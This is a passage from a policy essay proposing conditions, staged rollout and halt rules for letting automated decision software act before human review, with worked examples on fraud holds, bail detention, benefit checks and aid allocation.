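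The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Similar reasoning might apply to tools that only sort people for human attention. *When is a decision automated?* describes one that Britain's Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels. The levels determined how closely officials examined each applicant. Officials still made every decision, but the tool influenced which applicants they were likely to refuse.

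The American memorandum directed agencies to stop using high-impact systems that didn't meet its minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive those requirements. It also called for timely human review. But it applied only to federal agencies, so it didn't cover banks, platforms, state courts or Michigan's unemployment office.

None of the four rules requires an organisation to measure how long its wrong decisions last before it lets software act. The GDPR comes closest to setting a deadline. An organisation must tell people within a month what it has done about their request, or within three months in complex cases, which would be far too late to save a tenancy.

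### Five conditions for acting first

A gate based on the time to correction could work like this:

1. Name the exact action and classify its lasting harm. "Detect fraud" is too vague, because holding one payment and closing an account do very different damage. If nobody knows how much harm would remain after a reversal, assume the worst plausible answer.
2. Measure how often flags are right, and use the low end of the uncertainty range. Also check a random sample of unflagged cases for misses.
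3. Measure the slow end of the time to correction, which here means the time by which 95 percent of wrongly affected people are back in their old position. Count unresolved cases as still waiting.
4. Compute the action threshold from the harm at that slow end. Permit the action only if the low estimate of correct flags is above both the threshold and the fixed floor for that kind of action.
5. Show that staff can find and undo every similar decision if they discover a common mistake.

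The fifth condition depends on good records. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, recommend that a government system be able to reproduce any past decision from the same inputs. An office that has overwritten the old version of its model may be unable to tell which other people that version affected.

Using the slow end is deliberately cautious and will block some actions that would do more good than harm on average. But organisations usually measure correction times in a small trial with short queues, and a backlog can make everyone wait as long as the people who waited longest in the trial.

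### A payment on hold

Suppose a bank wants to act on its fraud flags before anyone reviews them. It first runs the software without acting on the flags, and 48 of 400 flagged payments turn out to be fraudulent. That is 12 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 16 percent. This trial can't show how long it takes to correct a wrongful hold, because no payments are held. The bank therefore checks records of its existing holds and sends some test cases through the appeals process, and finds that corrections take ten days at the slow end.

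As in the earlier example, a fraud costs £1,000, a hold on one payment costs an honest customer £5 a day, and a ten-day freeze of the whole account costs £400. The bank sets no floor for such mild actions.

| Action | Harm at the slow end | Action threshold | Low estimate of correct flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment | £50 | 4.8% | 9% | Permit |
| Freeze the account | £400 | 28.6% | 9% | Refuse |
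| Freeze that lapses after four days | £80 | 7.4% | 9% | Permit |

The full freeze fails even at the high estimate of 16 percent. It would pass if the bank either tripled the share of correct flags or ended every freeze within four days. The second option may be much easier if the bank has enough reviewers.

### A week in jail

Suppose a court wants its software to keep high-risk defendants in jail until a bail review a week later. The lasting harm may include a lost job or a guilty plea, so the action belongs in the most serious class. We can use Dobbie and Yang's estimate of $29,000 in lost earnings and benefits as a rough figure for the harm. It may be too high for one week, since many people in that study stayed in jail much longer, but it doesn't include the value of lost freedom.

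The week in jail can prevent only crimes that would have happened that week. About 8 percent of released felony defendants in large American counties were arrested for a new felony within a year. If the people the software flags have five times that risk, spread evenly over the year, about 0.8 percent would be arrested for a felony in any one week. Detaining them all would be worthwhile only if the average felony did about 130 times as much harm as a needless detention, or roughly $3.7 million. Most felonies aren't that harmful, though a killing may be.

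These figures are crude, because risk may be highest just after release and some crimes never lead to an arrest. But even if the weekly risk were ten times higher, 92 of every 100 people in jail would have committed no felony that week if released. Any minimum standard that required the flag to be right more often than not would rule out jailing people on it before review.

Because of the selective labels problem, the court also can't check whether the estimate still holds once the software is in use. The software could still suggest whom to release or which hearings to bring forward. A judge may also detain a defendant after hearing from them, because a machine is then no longer acting ahead of review.

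### From silence to action

A system that passes the gate on paper should be introduced in four stages, which is safer than letting it act on everyone the next day.

*Silent running*, in which nobody acts on the flags, shows how many are right and how many cases a day would reach the reviewers. In the *advice* stage, staff see the flags and make the decisions, so the organisation can measure whether staff catch the system's errors. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, suggests that British public bodies may have to stop at this stage when the law gives discretion to an official. The software would raise "red flags", and a person with the authority and competence to disagree would consider each case.

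In the next stage, *action after notice*, the software may start the process, but the person has time to answer before anything happens to them. HMRC adopted this default for its capped second rollout of child benefit checks. Notice doesn't work for fraud, because a thief would use the warning to empty the account, so the bank would have to go straight from advice to the last stage.

In the *capped action* stage, the software acts before review, but only on a limited number of people and for a limited time. The cap should rise only as evidence accumulates. If an office has taken n actions and none caused lasting harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that fewer than one action in 1,000 causes lasting harm, the office needs about 3,000 actions with no such harm. At 100 a week, that takes 30 weeks. The office also has to check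 on the people affected, because it can't assume that those who haven't complained are unharmed.

Landau and colleagues add that nobody in a pilot should end up worse off than under the old system. A benefit office could ensure this by giving each person the better of the old and new outcomes. A bank can't do the same for suspected thieves, so it needs a small cap instead.

A significant change should send a system back to an earlier stage. Canada's guide already treats an old system as new if a change to its scope or functions could affect decisions. HMRC's pilot was a reasonable test. But for the first rollout, HMRC used less experienced staff, searched five years of travel records instead of one, and moved the payroll check to the end, so the pilot's results no longer described the system in use.

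### When to halt

A system that meets the requirements for acting ahead of review when the review queue is short may no longer meet them when the queue grows. The organisation should therefore stop new actions when the expected time to correction exceeds the limit assumed in those requirements.

Counting only the challenges already in the queue gives the warning too late. Suppose a benefit office decides 100 challenges a day and has promised that nobody will wait more than four days. It has 200 challenges in the queue, so the wait appears to be two days. But it has also just stopped payments to 600 people who haven't replied yet, and usually half of the people in that position challenge the decision. If those 300 challenges arrive together, the queue will reach 500 and the wait five days, so the office should stop cutting off payments ahead of review now, before the challenges arrive.

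HMRC had no rule like this and recognised its backlog only in mid-October 2025. It could have forecast the backlog weeks earlier from the letters already sent.

When the rule takes effect, reviewers should continue with the open cases while new flags get a milder default. A bank, for example, could stop freezing accounts but keep holding single payments. If it dropped all protection, criminals could flood it with suspicious payments to trigger the halt and then move the money they care about. The bank should resume freezes only when the wait is well below the limit, so that the system does not keep switching on and off.

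The trigger should also be automatic, because a manager with a savings target will always have a reason to delay. Landau and colleagues recommend tracking the number and nature of challenges, and keeping an "off-ramp" that lets an agency abandon automation even after spending heavily on it. A high rate of challenges is a good reason to investigate, but a low rate may only mean that people can't find the appeal form.

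### Letting software grant but not refuse

Another safeguard is *one-sided automation*, in which software may approve a request but must pass every possible refusal to a person. Oriol Mir similarly distinguishes favourable automated decisions from unfavourable ones in a volume edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024). The 2023 Canadian text requires departments, from Level II upwards, to give an individual explanation when they deny a benefit or service, but not when they grant one.

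The approach works well when a wrong approval does little harm and is easy to reverse. Most claimants get their money immediately, and reviewers can focus on the doubtful cases. It works badly when money or places are scarce.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for distributing humanitarian aid that follows a strict version of the rule. The software may build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". So far, Nowak has trained it only on simulated choices. Suppose 500 families need help, the budget covers 100, and a person reviews the software's ranked list from the top. The family ranked 400th gets no aid, even though the software never rejected it. To make the human review meaningful, the agency would have to ensure that someone also reviews low-ranked families, for example by checking a random sample of them before it spends the whole budget.

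Software that may only approve claims can also lead to refusals by influencing the reviewers. If they know that the software approves every easy case, they may treat the rest as suspect. Suppose the software approves 800 of 1,000 claims, and 150 of the other 200 are also valid. An official who assumes that all 200 are flawed could refuse many honest claimants, and every refusal would be recorded as a human decision.

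Sometimes granting a request is the irreversible choice. A bank that approves a thief's transfer may never recover the money. If a platform gives an impostor access to someone's account and they read the private messages, it can't undo that. The software should be free to take whichever action people can undo, even when that means refusing the applicant.

| Setting | Software may act first to | A person should decide whether to |
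|---|---|---|
| Benefit claim | Continue the payments | Stop them |
| Flagged bank transfer | Hold it briefly | Send the money |
| Disputed account | Lock it briefly | Hand it to a new claimant |
| Triage | Move a patient up the queue | Tell an uncertain case to stay at home |

Even these choices have limits. Moving too many patients up the queue delays the sickest ones, and a brief lock becomes a long one if nobody reviews it. Bail has no clearly reversible option, because a released defendant may injure someone. That is a reason to have a judge available quickly rather than let software choose detention.

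### Could the gate do more harm than good?

Requirements for acting ahead of review may keep out systems that make fewer mistakes than people do. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households for cash aid. It missed 53 percent of the households it was supposed to reach. The government's options for choosing recipients by location would have missed 55 to 67 percent, so a requirement to miss fewer than half would have blocked the better method.

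When someone has to decide today, it is fair to compare the software with the next-best method, not with perfection. But an organisation can usually wait for review, so software that acts ahead of it should also do better than waiting. If 20 percent of the software's flags are correct and the threshold for a freeze is 28.6 percent, waiting is better than freezing, even if staff suspicions are correct only 15 percent of the time. Staff shouldn't freeze those accounts either. The same threshold should therefore apply to people, which would also stop organisations from using it just to protect old habits.

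Software still needs a cap, even if an individual official may not need one. Sales observes that mistakes in algorithms can be "rapidly and widely replicated". An official who forgets that travellers can come home by ferry will wrongly stop payments in one caseload, but a program with the same gap will do so across the country before anyone has won an appeal.

A second worry is that testing can also harm people. Suppose the bank's new software flags 1,000 payments a month, including 120 frauds that the existing checks miss. Each month of silent running lets £120,000 go to criminals. Holding all 1,000 payments would cost the 880 honest customers at most £44,000, even if every hold lasted ten days, so a year of silent running would be a serious mistake.

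This is a good argument against long fixed trial periods, but not against the gate. The bank needed only 400 flagged payments for its estimate, and collecting them would take about 12 days. A gate should specify how much evidence a system needs, so that mild actions with frequent, visible outcomes can pass quickly. Detention takes longer because the harm is greater and the outcomes are harder to observe. In a sudden attack, the bank could act on weaker evidence if each action expired within hours and someone outside the fraud team reviewed the decision the next day. Without that review, the bank would probably treat every busy week as an emergency.

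The most serious weakness is that the organisation seeking permission usually classifies the harm itself. Canada's questionnaire, for example, has a maximum of 169 risk points, but questions about a decision's impact, including its duration and reversibility, are worth only 52, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A department that gave the worst answer to every question about the decision and its impact, and scored nothing elsewhere, would get only 60 points, or 36 percent. That is Level II, where software may decide without a person. Real systems will score something in the other areas, but a simple program with devastating effects could still get a moderate rating.

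Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. If they earn at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, they can also deduct 15 percent from the risk score. A system with 95 points would then fall from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision, even if none of the mitigation work made its mistakes easier to reverse. Outside reviewers can catch some of these problems, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review only from Level II upwards, so a department that rates its system at Level I avoids review by the people most likely to question that rating.

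A gate can make this harder by giving unknown answers the highest score and by letting irreversible harm decide the class, whatever the other answers are. Someone outside the organisation should classify the harm, with help from people who have been through the process. The organisation should then have to compare its prediction with what happened. An office that predicted brief, reversible effects but can't say how long its reinstatements took, as HMRC couldn't, should lose permission to act before review until it can.
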